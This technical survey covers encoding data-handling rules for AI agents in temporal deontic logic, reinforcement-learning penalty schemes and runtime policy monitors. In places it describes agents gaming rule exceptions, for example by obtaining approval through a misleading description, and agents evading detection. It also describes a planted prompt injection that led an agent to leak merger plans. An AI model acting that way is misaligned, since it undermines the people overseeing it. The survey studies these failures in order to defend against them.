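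| Rule | What it means | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate duty | Whenever p holds, q must hold at once | F(p ∧ ¬q) |
| Maintenance duty | After p, q must hold in every state until the deadline | F(p ∧ (¬deadline U ¬q)) |
| Achievement duty | After p, q must hold at least once before the deadline | F(p ∧ (¬q U deadline)) |
| Exception | If r also holds, q isn't required | F(p ∧ r ∧ ¬q) |

The exception formula is true when the agent makes use of the exception, so it doesn't indicate a violation.

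For the data agent, "appr" is true in every state in which a signed approval is in force. The templates then give:

- R1 broken: F del
- R4 used: F(del ∧ appr)
- R3 broken: F(del ∧ (¬alert U deadline)), or F(del ∧ ¬F alert) if the only deadline is the end of the run

An approved deletion makes the first two formulas true, so something has to cancel the first. Neufeld and colleagues cancel it with penalties of equal size and opposite sign. The truth of the formulas alone doesn't show whether every deletion was approved, because "R1 broken" and "R4 used" are both true for a trace with one approved deletion and for a trace that also has an unapproved one. An auditor who wants a plain verdict should merge the two rules into F(del ∧ ¬appr).

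For R2, the violation is an alert with no deletion before it, written ¬del U (alert ∧ ¬del). A program that uses this formula, the merged formula and the version of R3 without a separate deadline reaches the right verdict in all six cases that an auditor would distinguish. It also detects when the agent acted in the wrong order. For example, an agent that sends an alert and then deletes records without approval breaks R2 and R3 as well as R1, because the alert was false when the agent sent it and no alert followed the deletion.

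F del is the negation of G ¬del, and F(del ∧ ¬F alert) is the negation of G(del → F alert). The violation formulas work better than the earlier translation because the program evaluates them separately. "Delete, alert" makes only the formula for R1 true, whereas "delete, report" makes both true, so R3 now matters. A violation also can't cause a contradiction, because it only makes one more formula true.

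The drawback of this encoding is that it yields no duties. After a deletion, the agent can't derive that it must send the alert. It can only compare possible continuations of the run and pick one that makes no further violation formula true.

Deadlines cause trouble when the agent breaks a rule repeatedly. Suppose an alert is due five minutes after each deletion, and the agent deletes records at 9:00 and 9:04. If the log marks both due times with the same word, "deadline", the formula for R3 applies the 9:05 deadline to the second deletion and reports a violation four minutes early. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) uses variables that store times to label each violation with when it occurred, so that each has its own deadline. The labels also help when a single alert follows several deletions. Under the plain formula F(del ∧ ¬F alert), that one alert satisfies the requirement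 for all of them, which may or may not be what the company wants.

### A paradox that dates can't solve

Some philosophers hoped to solve the puzzle about fallback rules altogether by considering time. According to *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic*, a history of the subject up to 1981, Patricia Greenspan tried to solve Chisholm's paradox by considering when a duty is in force. Castañeda then pointed to other relevant times, such as the time of the required action.

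The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this works well for a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her again on Saturday. On Monday, you ought to help her on Friday and ought not to apologise on Saturday. If you don't help on Friday, then from that point you ought to apologise on Saturday. The two duties about Saturday conflict in content, but they are never in force at the same time, which also removes the pragmatic oddity. The data agent fits the same pattern if it has a duty at 9:00 to delete nothing and send no alert, and a duty at 9:05, after a deletion, to send an alert.

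The solution depends on the violation coming before the response, and with the recoverable-mode rule the two coincide. The encyclopedia gives another counterexample, based on one by Prakken and Sergot, about the regulations for a cottage:

1. There ought to be no dog.
2. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign.
3. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign.
4. There is a dog.
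5. There ought to be no warning sign. (from 1 and 2)
6. There ought to be a warning sign. (from 3 and 4)

Temporal logics of this kind allow the step to line 6 whenever the condition concerns the present or the past, because such a condition is already settled. Lines 5 and 6 then apply at the same time and contradict each other. Attaching an explicit time to each line doesn't help, because the sign must be up while the dog is there, so every line has the same time.

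The rule behind line 6 also leads to a shorter contradiction. It is trivially obligatory that if there is a dog, there is a dog. There is a dog now, so there ought to be one, which contradicts line 1 without any mention of signs. These logics can represent a duty that someone broke in the past, but not a ban that is in force while someone is breaking it.

Many rules about data include a fallback that applies for as long as the main rule is broken. A company might forbid card numbers in a shared table, require a "restricted" label on any table that contains them, and forbid the label on other tables. A shared table that contains card numbers breaks the ban and needs the label until the numbers are removed.

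Gupta and colleagues cite the dog example as one that no analysis of time can solve. Their program returns the right answer, a dog with a sign. But it drops the ban on dogs once there is a dog, much as in their version of Chisholm's puzzle. Prakken and Sergot object to this kind of treatment. They use the example of the forbidden cottage fence, where an owner who puts up a white fence still has to pay any fine for having a fence at all.

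Violation formulas give the right result here. They are F dog, F(¬dog ∧ sign) and F(dog ∧ ¬sign), and only the first is true of a cottage with a dog and a sign. They avoid the contradiction because they never derive lines 5 and 6, which has nothing to do with time.

### DeoTEL

An agent can't work out its current duties from a list of violations alone. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeoTEL, a logic that derives duties over time and allows exceptions. It combines LTL's operators with equilibrium logic, the theory behind answer-set programming, and keeps that language's two kinds of negation, "-p" and "not p".

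In DeoTEL, P(del) means that there is explicit evidence against a ban on deletion, which is stronger than finding no ban. Three of the data agent's rules can then be written like this:

```
G( not P(del) → O(-del) )                    R1
G( appr → P(del) )                           R4
G( O(-del) ∧ del → Achieve(alert, deadline) )   R3
```

The first line bans deletion unless a permission can be proved, and the second line supplies one. The third line is triggered by a violation of the ban, "O(-del) ∧ del", so it applies only to unapproved deletions.

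"Achieve" stands for an achievement duty, which DeoTEL builds from a repeater, a marker with a formula and a list of stopping conditions. The formula holds while the repeater is in force. The repeater carries over to the next state unless a stopping condition is true or another rule cancels it. For a maintenance duty, the repeater produces a new O(q) in every state up to the deadline, so the program can count each state in which the agent fails. For an achievement duty, it produces O(q) only once, either when the agent does q or when the deadline arrives.

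Suppose the agent deletes records without approval in state 1, and the alert is due by state 4. If the agent sends the alert in state 3, the program derives O(alert) there and counts it as fulfilled. If the agent doesn't send it, the program derives O(alert) in state 4. The program derives no O(alert) in state 2, so a tool that shows an agent its current duties has to list the active repeaters too. The program can report a violation only if it has explicit proof that no alert was sent. A log with no entry for an alert isn't enough, unless another rule says that a missing entry means no alert.

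A simpler design would apply O to a whole temporal formula, as in "it is obligatory that an alert comes before the deadline". Soldà and colleagues reject it because of inheritance, meaning that a duty to pay by January would imply duties to pay by February, by March, and so on. Someone who never paid would break endless duties that nobody wrote, so a program couldn't count violations sensibly.

Deadlines need care even with repeaters. An alert sent in the same state as the deadline is on time in DeoTEL but late in the template by Neufeld and colleagues, although Neufeld and Ciabattoni worked on both. Developers should test this case.

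Repeaters also make permissions more precise. Some permissions can be used any number of times until they expire, while others, like the right to return a product, end after one use. A manager's approval to delete one table should also end after one use.

### Conflicting duties in DeoTEL

Unlike SDL, DeoTEL allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden, but only if the facts establish whether the agent does it. In that case, the agent has already broken one of the two duties.

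Soldà and colleagues test this with rules for a pandemic. Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report their quarantine before they test negative. Anyone violating quarantine must not report that they are in it. Suppose a person starts in quarantine, puts off the report and then leaves. When the negative test arrives, the report is both due and forbidden. If the program has no information about whether the person reports, the rules are inconsistent. If it has that information, it records one violated duty and one fulfilled duty.

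A developer can extend the example without changing the existing rules. A fine due by the end of the month can compensate for leaving quarantine, and the end of the lockdown can cancel the duties to stay and to report. If the developer makes the quarantine rule defeasible from the start, an emergency can also suspend it.

DeoTEL makes Forrester's paradox consistent, but when the killing happens, the program derives an unintended duty to kill alongside the ban on killing and the duty to kill gently. An agent that took the duty to kill as a goal would be dangerous. That duty comes from a line stating that a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill. A developer can leave the line out because DeoTEL doesn't apply inheritance to such cases automatically.

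Rules that offer a choice are harder to express. DeoTEL treats a duty to do A or B as either a duty to do A or a duty to do B. This blocks Ross's paradox, but it misrepresents a rule such as "notify the table's owner or the security team". The program would produce one answer set in which the agent must notify the owner and another in which it must notify the security team. In each answer set, choosing the other option would be a violation.

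The Privacy Act, by contrast, is easy to translate. Its third rule needs a defeasible ban on collecting medical information and the line G(P(pers) → P(med)). In Governatori's trace, nothing proves a permission to collect personal information, so nothing proves one for medical information, and the program reports both violations. If parliament added consent as a ground for collecting personal information, the only new line would be G(consent → P(pers)). The program would then derive the legal conclusions that Alechina and colleagues had to work out by hand.

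This expressive power makes reasoning in the logic computationally hard. Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the set. Soldà and colleagues identify a restricted form that still covers all their examples but is only PSPACE-complete, so it needs at most a polynomial amount of memory. They had not yet implemented DeoTEL but planned to do so with telingo, an existing solver for temporal answer-set programs.

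Rules in the restricted form can also be translated into ordinary LTL of manageable size. The translation treats "the alert is obligatory" as a basic statement that can be true or false in a state, separate from "the agent sends the alert". N1 to N4 had no such statements, so they had to represent what the company was allowed to do by what it would do.

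## Turning violations into penalties for learning agents

A logic can determine an agent's duties, but a separate mechanism has to make the agent act on them. One method assigns a penalty to each violation and trains the agent to keep the total low. Violation formulas suit this method because a program can check each one separately while the agent runs.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The goal is to find a policy, a way of choosing an action in every state, that collects as much reward as possible over a run. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. Many methods keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total discounted reward that will follow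 each action in each state.

### An automaton for each rule

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after the Star Wars device that makes droids obey. It gives an agent extra reward for satisfying temporal logic formulas. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) introduced the normative restraining bolt, which instead pairs each formula describing a violation with a penalty.

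A program first turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace step by step and enters a final state when the formula becomes true. The automaton for R1's violation formula, F del, needs only a start state and a final state. The one for R3 also needs a middle state, "alert owed", which it enters after a deletion and leaves when the agent sends the alert or the deadline passes.

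The automata run beside the environment, and the agent observes their states along with everything else. Otherwise it couldn't learn to send an alert only when it owes one, because the tables may look the same either way. With R for the ordinary reward and pᵢ for the penalty of rule i, the new reward for taking action a in state s is:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (the sum of pᵢ over all rules i whose automaton enters its final state at this step)

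Suppose the data agent gains 10 by deleting production records, because the deletion frees up storage. It then never sends the alert:

| Step | Automaton for R1 | Automaton for R3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tables | Start | Start | 0 |
| Delete | Final, then reset | Alert owed | 10 − p1 |
| Report to user | Start | Alert owed | 0 |
| Deadline passes | Start | Final, then reset | −p2 |

The resets are necessary because "at some point the agent deletes records" stays true forever after the first deletion. Without a reset, the agent would either keep receiving penalties for an old violation or receive none for new ones. For an immediate duty or an achievement duty, the automaton returns to its start state. For a maintenance duty, such as keeping records recoverable until an audit ends, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation. The duty remains in force, and each further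 step of non-compliance adds another penalty.

The reset rule also determines how violations add up. If the agent deletes ten tables in ten calls before a single deadline and sends no alert, it incurs p1 ten times but p2 only once, because R3's automaton was already in the "alert owed" state after the first deletion. A company that wants one alert per table needs a separate automaton for each table.

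### Why rewarding compliance backfires

Penalizing the agent for breaking rules is better than rewarding it for keeping them, because a conditional rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false. With rewards, the agent would receive one at every step in which nothing triggered the rule, so its total would grow with the length of the run.

Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which a travelling merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. In a small version, the merchant gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers, and a rule forbids taking wood. Bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or keep trying hopelessly to escape. After 15 attempts, the run ends and the merchant loses 50 points.

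Let r be the reward for each step of compliance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is above 103.14. But it goes to the market instead of lingering among the bandits only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r produces both behaviors. Changing the discount factor might help, but developers may already have tuned it for the agent's main task.

A data agent with such a reward might keep listing tables forever, collecting points for each step without a deletion. Penalties remove this incentive because an idle step earns nothing.

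### How large the penalties must be

For a worked example, suppose that sending the alert costs the agent 1, that it has nothing else to gain, and that discounting is negligible. It has three sensible options:

- Delete nothing: 0
- Delete and send the alert: 10 − p1 − 1
- Delete and stay silent: 10 − p1 − p2

After a deletion, the agent takes the smaller loss, either 1 for sending the alert or p2 for staying silent, so its best payoff from deleting is 10 − p1 − min(1, p2). It obeys R3 if p2 is greater than 1, whatever p1 is. It obeys R1 if p1 + min(1, p2) is greater than 10, which means p1 has to exceed 9 if p2 is above 1, or 10 − p2 if p2 is below 1.

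| p1 | p2 | What the agent does by choice | What it does after an accidental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Deletes and stays silent | Stays silent |
| 5 | 2 | Deletes and sends the alert | Sends the alert |
| 20 | 0.5 | Deletes nothing | Stays silent |
| 20 | 2 | Deletes nothing | Sends the alert |

A high penalty for silence can't make up for a low p1. It adds at most 1 to the agent's total penalty for deleting, because the agent can always send the alert instead. The agent in the third row is the most likely to escape notice, because it passes every ordinary test and its disregard for R3 appears only when a faulty tool deletes something.

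During training, an agent that soon learns not to delete data gets little practice at what to do after a deletion. In the merchant game, one rule forbids entering dangerous areas, and a fallback rule requires a merchant under attack to negotiate by giving up its goods. To test the fallback, the researchers had to force the merchant through a dangerous area. With penalties of 5 for entering and 120 for failing to give up its goods, the merchant gave up its goods in the first area and then avoided a second one that it could go around. Developers of a data agent would similarly have to stage some forbidden deletions in a sandbox.

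Discounting also affects when the agent complies. If the deadline is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting 19 steps to send the alert reduces the discounted reward the agent loses by sending it from 1 to about 0.14. The agent therefore learns to send the alert at the last moment. If the company wants the alert sent immediately, the rule has to require that.

Exceptions also give an agent an incentive to trigger them. An approved deletion is worth the full 10, because the exception formula for R4 cancels p1. The agent therefore gains by obtaining an approval, perhaps by describing the table misleadingly, if doing so reduces its reward by less than 10. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for deliberately triggering an exception to escape a rule. In one example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but may eat an orange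 one beside it in self-defence. Since ghosts are worth points, Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ones.

Alcaraz's remedy trains the agent to estimate whether its own actions switched a rule off. The agent then ranks its options first by violations, next by failures to comply with rules it switched off itself, and only then by reward. A stricter R4 that accepts only approvals the agent did not request could have a similar effect.

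### One penalty for every violation

The separate penalties in a restraining bolt solve a problem in earlier work. In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, a module that translates the current state and the rules into defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover then identifies the forbidden actions, and the supervisor removes these from the agent's options. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor keeps only those that break the fewest.

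The supervisor handled the merchant's fallback rule correctly when used as a filter, but the agent didn't know about the rules when it planned. A self-driving car might follow its planned route to a private road and only then find that it must not enter. If the street behind it is one-way, it can't legally turn back either.

Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore used the theorem prover during training to impose a fixed penalty for each forbidden action. This let the agent plan around the rules, but it no longer learned the fallback. Once the merchant was in a dangerous area, every available action counted as a violation and carried the same penalty, so it fought the bandits because that let it keep its goods.

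For the data agent, the same thing would happen with "don't delete, but if you delete, use the recoverable mode". A recoverable deletion breaks one rule and a permanent deletion breaks two, but both would get the same penalty, so the agent would use whichever mode was more convenient.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added violation counting. The agent first narrows its options to those with the fewest expected steps of non-compliance over the rest of the run. It then picks those that break the fewest rules immediately, and uses the task reward only to choose among the options that remain. With this change, the merchant gave up its goods, because fighting breaks two rules and giving up the goods breaks one.

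Because the agent puts long-run compliance first, it may also break a rule on purpose. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant entered the second because going around it would have forced it through two more. Whether this is desirable depends on the rule. For example, few companies would want an agent to delete one database table today because it predicted it would otherwise delete two tomorrow.

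Violation counting treats all rules as equally important, and the supervisor's logic has no deadlines. Restraining bolts allow deadlines and let penalties differ between rules, but someone has to choose the penalties.

### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) treat each rule as a separate objective with its own Q-values. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well as possible on every rule at once. Their first theorem is that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each rule. This follows because entering a final state counts as −1 for that rule's objective, so maximising the objective minimises the count.

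A maximally compliant policy is not guaranteed to exist. According to the study, one does exist if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the rules. R1 to R3 should normally meet this condition, because the agent can delete nothing and stay silent before a deletion, and send the alert after one. If another rule banned alerts at night, a deletion at 3 a.m. could leave no action that is optimal for both R3 and the new rule.

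Discounting makes later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 of a violation now, so two violations then are better than one now. The theorem concerns policies that are already maximally compliant, and it doesn't show that a particular set of penalties will produce one.

For conflicting rules, the study uses a strict order of priority. From all possible policies, it keeps those that are best for the most important rule. Among these it keeps the ones that are best for the second rule, and so on, with the agent's task in last place. A policy of this kind always exists, and the penalties that produce it come from a calculation in three steps:

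1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that would be optimal under some choice of penalties.
2. The program selects the one that respects the order of priority.
3. A linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under constraints, finds the smallest total penalty that makes this policy beat all the others.

In one test, the merchant's most important rule was to reach the market by sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With just the second rule, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both rules, it crossed the dangerous area on its route and avoided another that would have led to more resources.

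The calculated penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important rule had the larger penalty. This is probably because the merchant already had a reason to reach the market, where it gets paid, whereas the dangerous route was profitable. A developer who set penalties by importance alone could easily get the wrong behaviour.

The first step takes a huge amount of computation, because the number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states. For these two rules on a small map, it took about two and a half hours on one processor core and reportedly used 256 GB of memory. Developers only have to do it once, even if they later suspend a rule, but it is infeasible for a realistic environment.

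### The parked car

A strict order can also stop an agent from acting at all. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict order the car never leaves, however small the risk and however badly its owner needs to travel. Similarly, if every tool call might delete records through a software fault, a data agent that puts R1 strictly first should never call a tool.

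They propose searching for penalties by trial. A program picks some penalties, trains agents with them and scores the resulting behaviour. The score is the average game score, as a share of the maximum, plus a term for each rule:

bʷ × (the share of the rule's possible violations that the agent avoided)

Here w is the rule's rank, with higher numbers for more important rules, and b controls how strict the ranking is. With b = 10, a rule of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a rule of rank 1 has a weight of 10. The search will accept one more percentage point of violations of the rank 2 rule if this prevents more than ten points of violations of the rank 1 rule. As b grows, the method approaches a strict order. Two rules can share a rank.

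In a test with two rules, raising b improved compliance with the more important rule only slightly and made compliance with the other much worse. Alcaraz instead softens the strict order with a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, an agent may choose an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over one with no expected violations and a reward of 10. With either method, developers have to decide how much risk of breaking an important rule to accept, a decision that a strict order lets them avoid.

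### Pac-Man with conflicting rules

The 2026 study tested the method in Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating food pellets and loses if a ghost catches it. After eating a special pellet, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers combined four rules:

- Ban: eat no ghosts.
- Permission: blue ghosts are an exception to the ban.
- Hunger: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
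- Fallback: after eating a ghost, give up a turn.

They trained agents on six sets of these rules: the ban alone, the ban with the permission, hunger alone, hunger with the ban, hunger with the ban and the permission, and hunger with the ban and the fallback. They used two neural network algorithms, DQN, which learns Q-values, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. For each set of rules, they searched 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. In the final evaluation, they tested 20 separately trained policies per setting, each over 10,000 games.

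The agents easily learned the ban on eating ghosts when it was the only rule. Agents without rules ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With the ban, the average fell to 0.009 for DQN and 0.005 for PPO, and both won slightly more games. Their scores dropped from about 1,500 to between 840 and 870, mostly because they gave up the points for ghosts.

Hunger and the ban conflict, and hunger has priority, so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost per game. These are the averages per game for the conflict, with and without the fallback:

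| Rules | Algorithm | Hunger violations | Ban violations | Fallback violations | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None (baseline) | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Hunger, ban | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | n/a | 18% | 44 |
| Hunger, ban | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | n/a | 82% | 909 |
| Hunger, ban, fallback | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 77% | 856 |
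| Hunger, ban, fallback | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

PPO came close to the ideal in both cases. With the fallback rule, it gave up a turn after all but about 3 in every 1,000 ghosts it ate.

DQN failed on the conflict without the fallback. It mostly obeyed the less important rule and won only 18% of its games. Its violation counts make it look better than it was. In about half of its games, it neither ate a ghost nor broke the hunger rule, which is possible only if it played too badly to reach the rule's deadline, a score of 100. Evaluations that count violations should therefore also measure how well the agent does its task.

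The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search used PPO to choose the penalties for this conflict. But DQN had also done worse in preliminary trials with other penalties. Its recovery when the researchers added the fallback is odd, since an extra rule doesn't make the conflict easier. The new penalties may have suited it better.

PPO made the opposite error when it was given both the ban and the permission. It ate only 0.7 blue ghosts per game, while DQN ate 1.9, about as many as an agent without rules. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. An agent that can't recognise when an exception applies may avoid permitted actions, and counting violations won't reveal this.

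They also trained DQN agents on images of the game. The agents learned the ban and the hunger rule separately, but training failed on the sets that combined them. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, while the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the agent passed up its chance. R3 has the same structure because the alert has an immediate downside, while the penalty for silence comes at the deadline.

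### Low averages and guarantees

PPO violated the ban 0.005 times per game, eating about one forbidden ghost every 200 games. That rate is excellent for Pac-Man, but a data agent that wrongly deleted production records in one of every 200 runs would be unusable.

The theorem doesn't close this gap, because it concerns the expected number of violations, which can be minimal and still above zero. It also applies to optimal policies, which a neural network with limited training only approximates. DQN had a perfect record on the fallback, with about 170,000 ghosts eaten and no missed turn, but this is evidence about only 20 policies in one maze.

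All these methods also assume that a program can correctly label each state with the facts the rules mention. If a misleading error message hides a deletion from that program, the agent receives no penalty. When such labelling errors occur during training, the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes how to check fallback duties by proof instead of by counting. The checker finds the states that an agent would reach by violating the primary duty and verifies that the fallback duty holds from each of them. In one test, the researchers forced the agent to make a wrong move, then checked its fallback duty to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 70%. This method can check what happens after a violation even if the agent rarely commits one by itself, but a duty defined by a probability still allows failures.

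Developers can also combine penalties with a filter that blocks forbidden actions. Neufeld's 2022 study compared the options in a tiny Pac-Man maze with one ghost, over 1,000 games:

| Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.851 | 68.5% |
| Penalties in training | 0.142 | 82.0% |
| Filter during play | 0 | 46.6% |
| Both | 0.001 | 86.3% |

The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent kept making plans that the filter then blocked. Agents trained with penalties seldom needed blocking. Pac-Man ran into the single ghost in the last row by accident, just as he ate the special pellet, so the move wasn't yet forbidden when the filter checked it.

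## Policy languages and runtime monitors for language-model agents

Training reduces violations, but developers who use a commercial model through an interface usually can't retrain it. They can instead put a runtime monitor between the model and its tools. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. How much a monitor can enforce depends on its policy language. Several of these languages can express "allow" and "block" but not "you must now do this", which R3 requires.

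### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks the data agent to free up storage, and it writes a call that would delete a table of old orders. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, handles the call in four steps:

1. Intercept: code at the point where the agent's software sends out tool calls suspends the call before it has any effect.
2. Extract the facts: the monitor collects facts about the call (the tool and its arguments), about who is making it (from the credentials) and about what came before it (messages, tool results, approvals).
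3. Evaluate: a policy engine works out what the rules imply about this call.
4. Apply: the monitor either releases the call or blocks it and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else.

At the last step, AgenticRei, proposed in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, can also release the call with a duty attached. It appends the duty to the tool result as text for the agent to act on.

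FORGE's median policy evaluation time was under a millisecond in customer-service tests. AgenticRei took under 10 milliseconds, most of it spent passing messages between programs.

The first two steps are harder to get right. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts are accurate. The PocketOS agent destroyed a database through its hosting provider's interface, so a monitor attached only to its git commands would not have detected the call.

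Some monitors also rely on a language model to determine the facts. In *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a model judges whether statements such as "this argument is sensitive" are true, and a separate component checks the answers against logical rules. If a model misread "I'll get approval tomorrow" as an approval, the monitor would apply the rules correctly but still allow the agent to delete the table.

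### Permit, forbid and the single verdict

Cedar, which Amazon developed, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, are general-purpose languages for deciding whether to allow a request. In Cedar, R1 with R4 as its exception looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
unless { context.approved };
```

Here "context" contains facts that the application sends with the request. R2 has the same form and bans alerts unless the context records a deletion.

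Cedar combines rules in a fixed way, often summarised as "deny by default, forbid wins". The engine checks whether any forbid rule applies and whether any permit rule applies:

| A forbid rule applies | A permit rule applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Yes | No | Deny |
| No | Yes | Allow |
| No | No | Deny |

These four rows cover every possible request and each contains one verdict, so the engine always returns exactly one answer, whatever the rules are. This is convenient for a program that must act on every request, but it doesn't show that the rules agree.

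Suppose a developer writes R1 as a plain forbid rule and R4 as a separate permit rule. An approved deletion then falls in the first row, so the engine denies it. R4 never has any effect, and nothing alerts the developer to the conflict. FORGE also gives denials precedence, but lets developers choose the verdict for the last row.

The developer could instead leave out R1 and write only "permit deletion if approved", relying on the default to stop everything else. This works until a colleague adds a broad rule such as "maintenance agents may do anything to old tables". Unapproved deletions of old tables then fall in the third row, although an explicit forbid rule would still stop them.

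Because the engine evaluates one request at a time, it can also miss conflicts between verdicts. For example, one rule might ban alerts at night while another blocks every other call until the agent has sent an alert. An agent that deletes records at 3 a.m. then can't do anything, even though each denial is correct by itself.

R3 is the rule that Cedar and Rego can't express. A permit rule lets the agent send an alert and a forbid rule stops it from sending one, but neither requires the agent to send one. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, developers have to write a separate rule that checks whether the required event has occurred, and connect it to other rules by hand. For R3, this rule could block all other calls after a deletion until the agent sends the alert, but it wouldn't stop the agent from ending its run without sending one.

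### Solver constraints on tool arguments

A second kind of monitor encodes the policy as constraints for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over truth values, numbers and other data types can all be true together. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) gives each tool a list of variables that need values and a condition that must hold. A language model fills in the values from the conversation and the tool's arguments. The monitor allows the call if the policy, values and condition can all be true together. Otherwise, it blocks the call and shows the agent a smallest set of conflicting constraints. The agent can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user.

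Checking only whether a permission can be true is a weak test. Suppose a developer writes R4 as appr → may_delete, and the monitor checks whether may_delete can be true. If nobody has approved the deletion, the formula doesn't constrain may_delete, so the solver can make it true and the call goes through. Winston and colleagues encountered this mistake with an airline policy. A rule allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking, but nothing in the formal version ruled out later ones.

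The developer can fix this by writing that deletion is allowed *if and only if* there is an approval. But if the language model leaves "appr" without a value, the solver can still assume that an approval exists. The default is therefore the opposite of Cedar's, because the solver can choose values that permit the action wherever the constraints and facts leave them open.

The study used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent with 13 tools serves simulated customers under a 1,242-word company policy. GPT-4.1 played the agent, GPT-4o supplied the facts for the solver, and the researchers ran each of the 50 tasks four times. The share of database-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half without the checker to 29% with it. Since the study seems to measure validity against the changes the benchmark expected, some calls counted as invalid may not have broken any rule.

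Agents with the checker also made fewer correct changes, and their overall success rate was about the same. But their results were more consistent. The share of tasks solved on all four attempts was 26% lower than the share solved on a single attempt, compared with 40% lower without the checker.

These constraints can express R1 with its exception, and R2 if the values include whether a deletion has happened. They can't express R3, because the solver runs only when the agent proposes a call.

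### Datalog rules over the history of a run

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a database query language. The part of a rule before ":-" is true if everything after it is true. R1, R2 and R4 take four lines:

```
AfterDeletion(e) :- DeletedRecords(e).
AfterDeletion(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), AfterDeletion(d).
Deny(a) :- Delete(a), not HasApproval(a).      % R1 with R4
Deny(a) :- Alert(a), not AfterDeletion(a).     % R2
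```

The first two lines mark a deletion and every later event it may have influenced, directly or indirectly, so the application doesn't have to report the deletion separately. In Datalog, anything the program can't derive counts as false, so a missing approval blocks the call.

Palumbo and colleagues use the same pattern to stop data theft. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email may depend on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. To test the rules, they planted instructions in a document telling the agent to send out top-secret merger plans. An agent with only a warning in its prompt sent the plans in all five trials, while agents under the formal rules never sent them.

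Under R2, a monitor that tracks influence instead of clock time can block true alerts. Suppose one agent deletes a table, and a second agent that has had no contact with the first notices the table is missing and sends an alert. The deletion isn't in the second agent's history, so the monitor treats the alert as false and blocks it. Developers can avoid this by supplying deletions as facts about the whole system.

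Datalog can derive any conclusion that a developer defines, including "the agent owes an alert". But FORGE acts only on Allow and Deny, and it evaluates the rules only when the agent proposes an action. With AfterAlert defined in the same way as AfterDeletion, R3 can only be a gate:

```
Deny(a) :- AfterDeletion(a), not AfterAlert(a), not Alert(a).
```

This blocks every monitored action except the alert. It would also stop the agent from checking which records are missing. The alert should include that information, so a practical version would have to exempt read-only calls.

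### Temporal constraints in Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a monitor whose language includes the words "Before" and "After". It can state all four of the data agent's rules, with R1 and R4 merged into the first line:

```
Before(delete(table=t1), True, approve(table=t2), t1 == t2)   % R1 with R4
Before(alert(table=t1), True, delete(table=t2), t1 == t2)     % R2
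After(delete(table=t1), True, alert(table=t2), t1 == t2)      % R3
```

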